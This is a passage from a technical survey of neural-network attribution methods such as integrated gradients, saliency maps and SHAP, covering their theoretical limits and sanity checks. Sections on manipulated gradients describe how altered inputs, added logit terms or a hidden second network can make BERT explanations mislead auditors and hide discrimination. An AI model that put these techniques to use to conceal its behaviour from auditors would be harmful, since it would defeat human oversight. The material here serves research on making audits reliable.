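The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness has the same meaning as for IG, except that the baseline can be a collection of inputs. The scores then sum to the model's output on the input minus its average output over the collection.

"Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the linearity axiom. It concerns only additive models, which have the form $F(x) = f_1(x_1) + \ldots + f_n(x_n)$. The score of feature $i$ must equal the score it would get if the method explained $f_i$ alone. Together with completeness, this determines every score in an additive model. With a single baseline $x'$,

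$$A_i(F) = f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$$

so each feature is back in the one-feature case.

This narrower requirement also covers methods that violate the linearity axiom. On an additive model, the slope along feature $i$ depends only on $x_i$, so integrating it along any path gives $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$. Guided IG adapts its path to the network, but it gives the same scores as IG on these models. The theorem therefore applies whichever path a method uses.

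Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. Suppose someone wants to know whether the output rises or falls when feature $i$ increases slightly from its current value. They see the scores for one input and apply a rule that answers "rises" with probability $h$, which may depend on all the scores. The rule could simply answer "rises" whenever the feature's score is positive, or it could be far more elaborate.

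The quality of a rule depends on how it does in its worst cases. Let $R$ be the models in the class whose output rises, and $D$ those whose output falls. The theorem states that for any rule,

$$\inf_{F \in R} h\big(A(F)\big) + \inf_{F \in D} \Big(1 - h\big(A(F)\big)\Big) \le 1$$

where inf stands for the lowest value over the models in question. The left side adds the lowest probability of correctly answering "rises" to the lowest probability of correctly answering "falls". A perfect rule would reach 2. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0, so both reach 1 without looking at the scores. In this sense a complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing.

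This holds only if the class of models is rich enough to include models that behave in either way near the input and still reach any required value at the baseline. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces meet this condition, so neural networks can easily meet it too. The baseline must also be some distance outside the region around the input that the question is about, so that the function has room to change slope before it reaches the baseline.

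### How the proof works

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but receive identical scores. Here is the argument for a single baseline:

1. Choose a function $r$ that rises throughout a small interval around $x_i$, and a function $s$ that falls throughout the same interval.
2. Choose any number $c$. Extend both functions from the interval to the baseline so that $r(x_i) - r(x'_i) = c$ and $s(x_i) - s(x'_i) = c$. This is always possible, because the question puts no constraint on either function outside the interval.
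3. Build one additive model with $r$ as its function for feature $i$, and another with $s$. Use the same functions for all the other features in both models.
4. Because the method is complete and linear, feature $i$ scores $c$ in both models. Every other feature also has the same score in both, so the two lists of scores are identical.
5. Any rule must therefore answer "rises" with the same probability $p$ for both models. It is right with probability $p$ on the rising model and $1 - p$ on the falling one. These add up to 1, and the worst cases over the whole class can't be better.

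Step 2 needs very little flexibility, because a single bend is enough to reverse the local behaviour. With a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and $c = 1$, let $r(x) = x$. Let $s$ have a slope of about 1.22 from 0 to 0.9, reaching $s(0.9) = 1.1$, and a slope of −1 from 0.9 to 1.1.

The proof also works for other pairs of behaviours, such as one model being flat near the input and the other steep. It covers any processing of the scores, because the rule can be any function of them. Ranking the scores, taking their absolute values or feeding them to another neural network can't recover a difference that they don't contain.

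### Local behaviour, spurious features and recourse

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three tasks. The example above illustrates the task of describing local behaviour, or how the model would respond to a small change.

A score of zero doesn't show that a model ignores a feature, which is what an auditor needs to know when checking for features the model shouldn't use. The dummy axiom guarantees only the converse, that a feature which never affects the output scores zero. For example, the function $2x - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 0.5$, then falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, IG gives $x$ a score of zero, although the output is changing at a rate of −2 at that input. If $x$ were an applicant's age on a scale from 0 to 1, an auditor relying on this score would clear a model that treats people in the middle of the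 range quite differently from people at either end.

The remaining task is algorithmic recourse, which means telling someone what they could change to get a better decision. Suppose a lender's model adds one point for each open credit account up to three, and subtracts one for each further account. An applicant with four accounts gets 2 points, and with a baseline of no accounts, IG gives the feature a score of +2. A fifth account would reduce the points to 1, and closing one would raise them to 3, but the applicant might conclude from the positive score that more accounts would help.

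*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes the mismatch in terms of recourse. SHAP divides the model's output among the features. A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input that would get a different prediction, which is what an applicant who wants a loan needs. The parts of that explanation need not add up to the model's output.

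### Querying the model directly

The obvious way to find out what would happen if a feature changed is to change it and run the model. One extra evaluation at $x = 1.1$ distinguishes all three functions in the opening table. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that, for a specified task, repeated model evaluations can outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated.

The number of evaluations needed depends heavily on the precision someone wants. Suppose the aim is to estimate how often the output rises when feature $i$ takes a random value near its current one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives

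$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

as the number of evaluations that will put the estimate within $\epsilon$ of the true proportion with 95 per cent confidence. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ this is about 18,400 evaluations, but for $\epsilon = 0.1$ it is only 185. The rougher estimate costs about as much as a typical run of IG.

Random sampling compares less favourably with IG when someone has questions about many features. One run of IG scores every feature, whereas 185 evaluations answer one question about one feature. Random sampling can also miss a narrow range in which the output behaves differently. It also requires deciding which changes are realistic. This is fairly easy for a number such as income, but it isn't clear what counts as a small change to a word, and the answer may depend on whether the replacement is a synonym, an antonym or a mask token.

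That decision is arguably an advantage, because it forces people to say what they want to know. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) finds the same gap in work on images, text and graphs. Researchers develop an explanation method around a technical problem, and practitioners then hope to use it for decisions it wasn't designed to support.

### How far the result reaches

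The theorem shows that IG can be misleading for some models in a rich class, but it doesn't give the proportion of trained networks for which this happens. In the proof, the bends of the additive models are chosen to make the scores match, and there is no reason to expect training to produce such pairs.

How often the IG score and the slope at the input differ in sign depends on how much the output bends between the baseline and the input. Take a single feature, divide the path into equal stretches, and let each stretch have a slope of 1 or −1 with equal probability. With one stretch, the signs always match. They differ 25 per cent of the time with three stretches, 38 per cent with 11, and 46 per cent with 101, which is almost as bad as guessing. These figures describe random functions, so they don't replace measurements on trained networks.

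Trained networks probably vary a great deal in how well IG scores indicate local effects. The shallow film-review classifier that Ancona and colleagues tested behaved almost linearly, so a word's IG score would be a good guide to its local effect. The Inception network was saturated at full brightness, like the second function in the opening table. Its scores summed to a large change in output, but slightly brightening or dimming the original photograph would have hardly changed the output.

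The theorem also does not apply to questions only about the difference between the input and the baseline. For an additive model, $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$ is exactly the effect of resetting feature $i$ to its baseline value. So a customer who asks how much each factor added to an insurance premium, compared with a standard customer's, gets a correct answer. People also often want to compare a sentence with a version that is missing some words, and many tests of attributions measure this difference by removing tokens.

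When features interact, a complete score can fail even at this easier task, as when IG gave $x_2$ no credit in $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Completeness guarantees only that the scores sum to a difference in the model's output.

### Is the result surprising, and are gradients exempt?

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones, calls the theorem unsurprising. It argues that a list of scores is a kind of linear model, which nobody should expect to capture a highly nonlinear one. It gives its own impossibility result for simple functions, where it argues that failure is more surprising. It also objects that Bilodeau and colleagues don't suggest a way forward.

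The first complaint is only partly fair. The functions in the opening table have at most one bend, so the failure doesn't require a highly nonlinear model. The gradient, like IG, gives one number per feature, yet it gives the local slope exactly. IG misses the slope because completeness requires its scores to sum to the change in output between the baseline and the input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and evaluating the model directly, but that is advice about how to work, not a better attribution method.

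Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that going back to plain gradients, which aren't complete and so fall outside the theorem, doesn't help if the aim is to predict the model's behaviour at other inputs. They represent a user's background knowledge as a class of possible models. Seeing the prediction at one input rules out some of these models, and seeing the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if it has some chance of reducing the number of combinations of predictions that the remaining models can produce on a random sample of other inputs.

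By this definition, gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, even if the size of the gradient is bounded. The proof changes a function only in a tiny region around the explained input, so that it can have any permitted gradient there while its predictions on the sample stay the same. For example, $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. Smilkov and colleagues found fluctuating gradients in a trained Inception network, which suggests that the problem isn't only theoretical.

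Günther and colleagues find a similar pattern for SHAP, which is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but becomes informative when the depth is limited. They extend their results to users who see explanations for any finite number of inputs. They think uninformative explanations are less of a problem in debugging and exploration than in legal or safety-critical settings, where people need to rely on the conclusions they draw.

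More helpfully, they prove that gradients are informative when there is a limit on how fast the gradient can change. A limit of this kind would rescue IG as well, at least with one feature. Suppose the input is at distance $d$ from the baseline, the IG score is $c$, and the slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. The slope at the input must then lie between

$$\frac{c}{d} - \frac{\beta d}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{c}{d} + \frac{\beta d}{2}$$

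With $c = 1$ and $d = 1$, the slope is certain to be positive if $\beta$ is below 2. A nearer baseline or a smoother model narrows the range. ReLU networks have no such limit because their slopes jump at every bend, so one would have to show separately that a particular network is close enough to smooth.

### Learning scores for a stated task

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) respond to the theorem by training the scores. They attribute a language model's output to its internal components, such as attention heads. The components' scores determine how much of each component's original value to keep and how much to replace with its value from a different input. Each training step draws a random budget $k$, the total amount to keep, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original behaviour as well as possible within that budget. The trained scores give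 an ordering of the components.

They give two reasons why the theorem doesn't apply. The first is that the learned scores are neither complete nor linear. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't affect the procedure, so the sum of the scores has no fixed relation to the output. A component trained by itself would keep its starting score of zero, so linearity would require every score to be zero.

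This reason is weak by itself, because subtracting the average from a list of IG scores also breaks completeness, yet two models with identical IG scores would still have identical scores afterwards. The other reason, which Arora and colleagues consider much more important, is that training directly optimises a stated objective, as Bilodeau and colleagues had asked. The resulting scores depend on how the model responds when components are replaced, so the method measures the behaviour it is meant to describe.

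The mathematics of the first training step shows how close the method starts to the older ones. All scores begin at zero, so with $N$ components each one keeps the same share $t = k/N$ of its original value. For an objective to be maximised, the first step changes the score of component $i$ by an amount proportional to

$$t(1 - t)\left(g_i(t) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j g_j(t)\right)$$

where $g_i(t)$ is gradient times input for that component, computed in the partly replaced model, and "input" means the difference between its original and replacement values. The step is therefore gradient times input, centred by subtracting the average over all components.

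Different budgets put the model at different points between full replacement and the original. Averaging the step over all budgets averages $g_i(t)$ over the whole range, as IG does. With plain gradient descent and budgets drawn uniformly, the expected change is proportional, up to an error of order $1/N$, to

$$\int_0^1 6t(1 - t)\,g_i(t)\,dt$$

minus the average of this quantity over all components. That is centred IG with more weight on the middle of the path. The weight is 1.5 halfway along and 0.54 at a tenth of the way from either end. Another distribution of budgets makes the weights equal and gives ordinary IG, apart from the centring.

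After one step, then, the expected ordering is that of a weighted IG, and the construction in the proof still works against it as long as the bend away from the input also compensates for the weights. Any advantage must come from later steps, when the scores are no longer equal and training tries combinations of components that the straight path never visits. Even then, the ordering only reflects which components to keep to preserve the output, because that is what the objective measures. It doesn't show whether a small increase in a component would raise or lower the output.

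## Shifted inputs, randomised weights and manipulated gradients

Bilodeau and colleagues built pairs of models that behave differently but receive identical scores. Scores may even stay much the same after a network's learned weights are randomised. Conversely, two models can make the same predictions but receive different scores. Researchers have looked for both problems, and defenders of the methods have disputed several of the results.

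### Shifted inputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, add the same constant to every input and adjust the network's first layer to cancel it. With one feature, let the first network be $f_1(x) = wx + b$. The second network receives $x + m$ instead of $x$. It has the same weight but a bias of $b - wm$, so

$$f_2(x + m) = w(x + m) + b - wm = wx + b$$

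For example, let $w = 2$, $b = 1$ and $m = 10$. The first network receives 3 and outputs 7. The second receives 13, has a bias of −19 and also outputs 7.

| Score | First network at 3 | Second network at 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 26 |
| IG, baseline 0 in both networks | 6 | 26 |
| IG, baseline 0 in the first and 10 in the second | 6 | 6 |

The shift raises gradient times input by $wm$, which is 20. In a linear model, integrated gradients equals $w(x - x')$, so it rises by the same amount unless the baseline $x'$ shifts too.

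Kindermans and colleagues argue that scores should stay the same under such a shift, a requirement they call input invariance. This requirement doesn't follow from implementation invariance, because $f_1$ and $f_2$ are different functions. They return the same output when one receives the original input and the other receives the shifted input, but different outputs when both receive the same input.

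Their main experiment used a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs, trained on MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on black backgrounds. Pixel values ran from 0 for black to 1 for white in the first version, and from −1 to 0 in the second. Accuracy was 98.3 per cent in both. The two versions gave identical gradient maps, but different maps for gradient times input and for IG with a baseline of zero. IG with a black baseline gave identical maps, because the baseline shifted from 0 to −1 with the data.

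On the second scale, zero stands for white. Since $f_2(x) = f_1(x - m)$, running IG on the second network with a baseline of zero gives the same scores as running it on the first network with a white baseline. Both maps are correct, but one divides up the change in output from a black image and the other the change from a white image. For IG, then, the experiment mainly shows that the baseline should be defined by what it represents, such as a black image, and not by a number. The problem is more serious for gradient times input, which always measures from zero.

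The shift can also vary from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues added a faint drawing of a cat to every digit. To make gradient times input produce any desired map $s$ for a particular image, they solved for the shift, pixel by pixel:

$$m = \frac{s}{\nabla f_1(x)} - x, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad (x + m)\,\nabla f_1(x) = s$$

The shift was limited to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible. Gradient times input then showed a cat, as did IG with either a zero baseline or a uniformly black one, although the predictions were unchanged. PatternAttribution, which estimates its reference point from the covariance of the data, didn't show the cat.

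A uniformly black image no longer represents a missing digit when every picture in the data contains a cat. IG would return its original scores if the cat were also added to the black baseline. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data to undo the shift would also fix many of the methods, but this requires knowing about the shift. A cat is easy to notice in a heat map of a digit, but they worry that people would miss a similar distortion in text or audio.

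BERT allows the same kind of shift, since adding a vector $c$ to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position vector leaves all predictions unchanged. If the gradient for a token is $g$, its gradient-times-input score changes by $g \cdot c$, which can be any amount. IG scores can also change if the baseline is zero embeddings, but they stay the same if it is mask tokens, because the mask token's embedding also moves by $c$. This is another reason to prefer a real token as the baseline.

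### Randomised weights and labels

Guided backpropagation gave identical maps with and without the constant shift in the MNIST experiment, so it passed the test. An edge detector would also pass, because adding a constant to every pixel does not move the edges. A method can therefore satisfy input invariance without depending on anything the network has learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of whether a saliency map depends on the network's trained weights and on the training labels. In the parameter test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, from the output layer down to the first, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. They also randomised one layer at a time. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a second network until it had memorised more than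 95 per cent of them, though it could only guess on new images. If a method gives similar maps before and after either change, its maps can't help find faults in what the network learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" applied the parameter test to an Inception network trained on ImageNet, and both the parameter and label tests to smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients. Guided backpropagation failed the parameter test because its maps hardly changed however many layers had their weights randomised. Its maps did change in the label test, which uses a network trained on random labels, but they still highlighted plausible parts of the digits.

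For IG and gradient times input, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of the network. The rank correlation between the absolute values of the scores before and after randomisation also stayed high. But when they kept the signs, it fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

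The bird remains visible because both methods multiply by the input. With random weights the gradients are close to random, but multiplying a photograph of a bird by random numbers still produces an image that looks like a bird. Someone looking at the map might therefore credit the network with finding the bird. The signs of the attributions come from the gradients, so they change with the weights.

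### Similarity measures and the role of noise

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had earlier reported in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* that networks with random and trained weights produce similar explanations, visually and by numerical measures. Two of IG's inventors, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), replied in a note on the paper. They traced the result for IG to two choices: dropping the signs of the attributions and counting pixels that score zero in any network.

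Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline they always score zero. Suppose a share $q$ of the pixels scores zero in both maps, while the absolute scores of the others are unrelated. In a large image the rank correlation is then

$$\frac{3q}{3q + (1 - q)^2}$$

which is 0.98 for $q = 0.8$. The earlier paper's correlations of nearly 1 therefore reveal almost nothing about the network.

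Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison on 50 MNIST images. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to zero. When they used absolute values and only the non-black pixels, it levelled off at about 0.4. They got 0.424 by multiplying the same images by unrelated random numbers, so the remaining similarity comes from the pixel values that both maps share. They claimed only that the earlier experiment hadn't shown IG to be untrustworthy.

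Some similarity measures also reward noise. Adebayo and colleagues used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point to one of its factors:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so they score as very different. A method that ignored the network and returned random numbers would therefore get an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may also be noise.

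Binder and colleagues also ranked the methods by blurring the highest-scoring patches in 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measuring how far the output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and IG. Guided backpropagation had ranked below all three on SSIM after randomisation. Blurring has its own biases, as the tests of image baselines showed, so this ranking may not be right, but the two tests can't both be reliable measures of quality.

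Part of the discrepancy arises because randomising the top layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a stretch of grass, the grass can't affect the output whatever the weights above them, and a faithful map should give it a low score both before and after randomisation. Large activations in the lower layers also tend to keep their influence. If their total contribution to a unit with random weights is positive, Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that the same number of activations, each at least five times smaller, has at most about a 6 per cent chance of contributing more.

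Residual connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones because the residual connection carried the signal around that layer. A faithful map should therefore hardly change. They conclude that randomisation can show whether a method responds to the weights at all, but that researchers shouldn't use it to rank methods that do.

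Recent papers still get different answers from different measures. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers of the image classifier VGG16 left SplitLRP's maps with a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, which suggests no change, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, but one of its two replacements, the rank correlation of absolute scores, can stay high simply because two maps share the same input.

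### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the images could explain why maps stay the same when weights are randomised. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network may respond mostly to that digit, and a trained network should use it too, so even a good method could highlight it for both networks.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the trained network had to use a more specific part of the image. In one, they removed the bottom half of some digits, and the network had to identify the incomplete images. In another, they placed two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs when the network had random weights, but only the relevant one after training on the task. It therefore passed the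 parameter test that it had failed on ordinary images. They compared only guided backpropagation and the gradient, so their experiments don't test IG directly.

This rules out the strongest reading of Adebayo and colleagues' result, that guided backpropagation never depends on the network, but it is less help to someone working with ordinary photographs. If a trained and a random network give the same map for a photograph, the map provides no evidence about the training, even if it highlights the right object. Sarpong and Commey treat the two tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for a particular task. Yona and Greenfeld's results suggest that researchers should also report the task with the outcome, because a method can fail on one task and pass on another.

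### Randomisation tests on transformers

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran the parameter test on a BERT classifier fine-tuned on SST2, with ten random draws of the weights at each stage. For IG both with and without the factor $x - x'$, the median cosine similarity and median rank correlation between the scores before and after randomisation were close to zero. Shuffling the training labels also produced visibly different explanations.

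They conclude that these methods are more sensitive to randomisation for text than for images. A photograph remains visible when multiplied by random gradients, but an embedding has no visible structure. A token's score also sums 768 products, and positive and negative products tend to cancel. However, they used cosine similarity for BERT and SSIM for Inception. When they computed the signed rank correlation for Inception, it also fell to about zero after they randomised the last layer. Their results therefore show that IG's signed scores depend on BERT's weights, but are weaker evidence of a difference between text and images.

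Kokhlikyan and colleagues also measured max-sensitivity, which is how much the scores change when the embeddings change slightly. Averaged over ten sentences, it was 0.330 for the trained BERT and between 0.271 and 0.336 across the stages of randomisation. They take these stable values as a sign that the explanations remained trustworthy. But a method can explain a random network just as stably as a trained one, so low max-sensitivity does not show that the scores reflect anything learned.

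A recent test on an image transformer shows how misleading cosine similarity can be. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a map built into the transformer had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after full randomisation of the weights, although only 10.9 per cent of the top tenth of patches were the same, about what chance would give. The cosine is high because the map is smooth and has no negative scores. IG changed more than any other method, with a cosine of 0.628. Even a cosine that low may mean almost no resemblance if the comparison dropped the signs of the IG scores, because the absolute values of two unrelated lists of normally distributed numbers have a cosine of $2/\pi$, or about 0.64.

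### Adding the same function to every logit

Randomising weights destroys a model's predictions. The earlier example of adding a background pixel's value to every logit showed that gradients can also change while every prediction stays the same. This works for any function $g(x)$, because the factor $e^g$ cancels in the softmax:

$$\frac{e^{z_c + g}}{\sum_i e^{z_i + g}} = \frac{e^g\, e^{z_c}}{e^g \sum_i e^{z_i}} = p_c$$

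But the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla z_c$ to $\nabla z_c + \nabla g$. Since $g$ can be any differentiable function, Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the gradient of a single logit may contain no information about how the classifier chooses between classes.

IG is also vulnerable to this manipulation if it explains a single logit. By linearity, adding $g$ to the logit adds the IG scores of $g$ to the original scores. The new scores still pass the completeness check because the logit itself has changed. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem by applying GradCAM to VGG19, another image classifier. The alteration strongly distorted the heat maps computed from logits but did not change those computed from probabilities.

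$g$ cancels when the output being explained is a probability or the difference between two logits. Lerma and Lucas also tried the logarithm of the probability, mainly with versions of GradCAM, and with few exceptions saw no noticeable difference from using the probability itself. This is expected for any method that uses the gradient at a single point, because $\nabla \log p_c = \nabla p_c / p_c$, so taking the logarithm divides every entry of the gradient by the same number.

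Even so, the logit gradients of ordinary networks often pick out the object in a photograph. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest an explanation based on probability densities. If all classes are equally common, a classifier's logits can define a density over images of each class:

$$p(x \mid y = i) \propto e^{z_i(x)}$$

The gradient of a logit is then the direction in which an image becomes more typical of the class, according to this density. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that training incidentally brings the density close to that of real images. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by adding a training term that brings the two densities closer. The gradients became more structured and more useful as explanations, although accuracy fell from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent. Pushing the densities apart had the opposite effect on the gradients.

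If Srinivas and Fleuret are right, a sensible-looking logit gradient may show what the network has learned about how dogs look, for example, but not which features it uses to distinguish them from cats. They also recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy when pixels are erased in tests, because a change in a logit could reflect only the density.

### Altered images

An attacker can also change the scores by altering the input rather than the network. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered 512 ImageNet photographs by at most 8 brightness levels per pixel without changing the predicted labels. With random noise of this size, the original and altered photographs shared, on average, less than 30 per cent of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels under the gradient, IG and DeepLIFT. Deliberately chosen alterations changed the scores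 more, and in one photograph of a truck they moved the highest scores to a cloud above it. IG was the most robust of the three methods.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient correctly measures the network's slopes at both the original and the altered image. The maps differ because those slopes differ, so the fragility comes from the network. This is a fair defence of the gradient as a measure of local sensitivity. But it doesn't help a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy, one of their examples, because the maps for two scans that look identical could highlight different places.

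### Misleading gradients in BERT

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, considered a developer who wants to mislead an outside auditor. They combined BERT classifiers with a small second network that barely affects the predictions but has very large gradients for chosen tokens, which in one version were stop words such as "the" and "of". The combined model made the same prediction as the original for 99 per cent of examples in a film-review task and 98 per cent in a task about whether one sentence implies another.

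The table shows how often a stop word received the highest score in a film-review sentence. For the last column, Wang and colleagues also retrained the original classifier to have small gradients. The gradient scores are absolute values of gradient times input.

| Method | Original model | Combined model | Combined model after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 13.9% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 12.5% | 95.5% | 96.6% |
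| IG | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.7% |

Accuracy was 92.7 per cent for the original model, 92.2 per cent for the combined model and 92.7 per cent after retraining. An auditor using gradient times input would have found a model that performed normally and seemed to rely almost entirely on stop words.

The same technique could hide discrimination. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell surgeons' biographies from physicians', using data in which female surgeons and male physicians were rare. In the original model, the average gradient score of gender pronouns was 15 per cent above that of all tokens. In the combined model it was 56 per cent below, though accuracy changed by only about 0.3 percentage points. With IG, pronouns scored 43 per cent above average in the original model and 54 per cent above in the combined one.

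Wang and colleagues credit implementation invariance for IG's resistance, reasoning that models with nearly the same predictions should get nearly the same scores. But the axiom applies only to models whose outputs are identical for every input. For example, adding $0.01\sin(100(x_1 - x_2))$ to a model never changes its output by more than 0.01. Yet at every point on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the added term has a slope of 1 in $x_1$ and −1 in $x_2$, so the IG scores for these inputs change by 1 and −1.

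When Wang and colleagues applied IG to the second network alone, a stop word ranked first in 98.7 per cent of the film-review sentences. This suggests a different explanation. In the combined model, the second network's scores were probably too small to matter beside the original classifier's. Retraining the original classifier to have small gradients would shrink its IG scores too, which fits the rise to 46.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues hadn't designed the second network to mislead IG, so an attack aimed at the whole integration path might do better.

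They recommend that auditors use several methods that differ as much as possible. Methods that only query the model, such as SHAP, are unaffected by misleading gradients, but other researchers have found ways to fool them. Fine-tuning the model again might remove the manipulation, but it would also change the model, so if the scores then shifted, the auditor couldn't tell whether the original had been tampered with.

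## Layer normalisation and the loss of the signal

BERT's gradients can mislead even without tampering. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) traced gradient times input backwards through a transformer, one component at a time, and checked whether the scores kept the same total. Attention heads and layer normalisation both changed the total, with especially severe loss in layer normalisation.

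### What happens to the total

Software adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance so that layer normalisation never divides by zero. Without the gain and bias, the step turns a token's vector $x$ into

$$y = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

If $\epsilon$ were zero, the step would be homogeneous of degree 0, and by Euler's theorem the gradient times input scores would sum to zero. To find what a small $\epsilon$ leaves over, multiply $x$ by $t$. The mean and standard deviation grow by the same factor, so

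$$y(tx) = \frac{t(x - \mu)}{\sqrt{t^2\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

The derivative with respect to $t$ at $t = 1$ is

$$\frac{x - \mu}{(\sigma^2 + \epsilon)^{1/2}} - \frac{\sigma^2(x - \mu)}{(\sigma^2 + \epsilon)^{3/2}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}\,y$$

By the chain rule, an output $f$ that depends on $x$ only through $y$ therefore satisfies

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}\sum_i y_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i}$$

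Ali and colleagues reach the same equation by treating mean subtraction and division separately. The subtraction has degree 1 and preserves the total, so the division causes the entire loss.

BERT's code sets $\epsilon$ to $10^{-12}$. A vector of 768 numbers with a mean of zero and a length of 1 has a variance of about 0.0013, which makes the factor about $8 \times 10^{-10}$. A total of 5 after normalisation is therefore about $4 \times 10^{-9}$ before it. BERT-base has 25 of these steps, one after the embeddings and two in each layer. Biases, attention and curved activation functions add to the total between steps, so the shrinkage doesn't compound across all 25, but the amounts they add have no fixed relation to the output.

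Individual gradient times input scores can be large even when they sum to zero. The vector (3, 3, 1, 1) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so its normalised version is (1, 1, −1, −1). Suppose the output is the first normalised number, 1. Raising the second number in the original vector lowers this output because it raises both the mean and the standard deviation. The gradient is (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0), so the scores are 1.5, −1.5, 0 and 0.

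### Scoring BERT's summed embeddings

BERT normalises the sum of each token's word, position and segment vectors before using it, which affects token scores in several ways.

BERT normalises each token's vector separately, so the dot product of each token's summed embedding with its gradient is almost zero, however much the token matters. Software usually works in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. Rounding errors would be larger than these scores and make the ranking of tokens close to arbitrary.

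The same principle is familiar from research on training. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization* (2024) states as a lemma that if rescaling a weight matrix doesn't change the loss, the matrix has a zero inner product with its gradient. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) gives the geometric reason: the loss is flat in the direction of the weights.

The result is different for someone who scores only the word vector $w$ and leaves out the position and segment vectors, whose sum is $p$. The gradient $g$ is the same for each part of the sum. Since $g \cdot (w + p)$ is almost zero,

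$$g \cdot w \approx -\,g \cdot p$$

The word's score need not be small, but it equals the score of its position and segment vectors with the sign reversed, so it is hard to interpret as the word's own contribution. Scoring the output vectors of the first normalisation avoids both problems.

### The mean of the slopes

Some studies reduce a token's 768 slopes to one score by taking their plain mean. In BERT that mean is zero for every token. Adding the same constant to every number in a vector changes $\mu$ by that constant and leaves $x - \mu$ unchanged, so the output doesn't change and the slopes sum to zero. This holds exactly for any value of $\epsilon$, both for the word vector and for its sum with the position and segment vectors.

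Xu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization*, prove that the gradient at the input of a layer normalisation always has a mean of zero. Ranking BERT's tokens by this mean therefore reflects rounding errors. The gradient's length and the mean of its absolute values don't have this problem.

### Integrated gradients from a zero baseline

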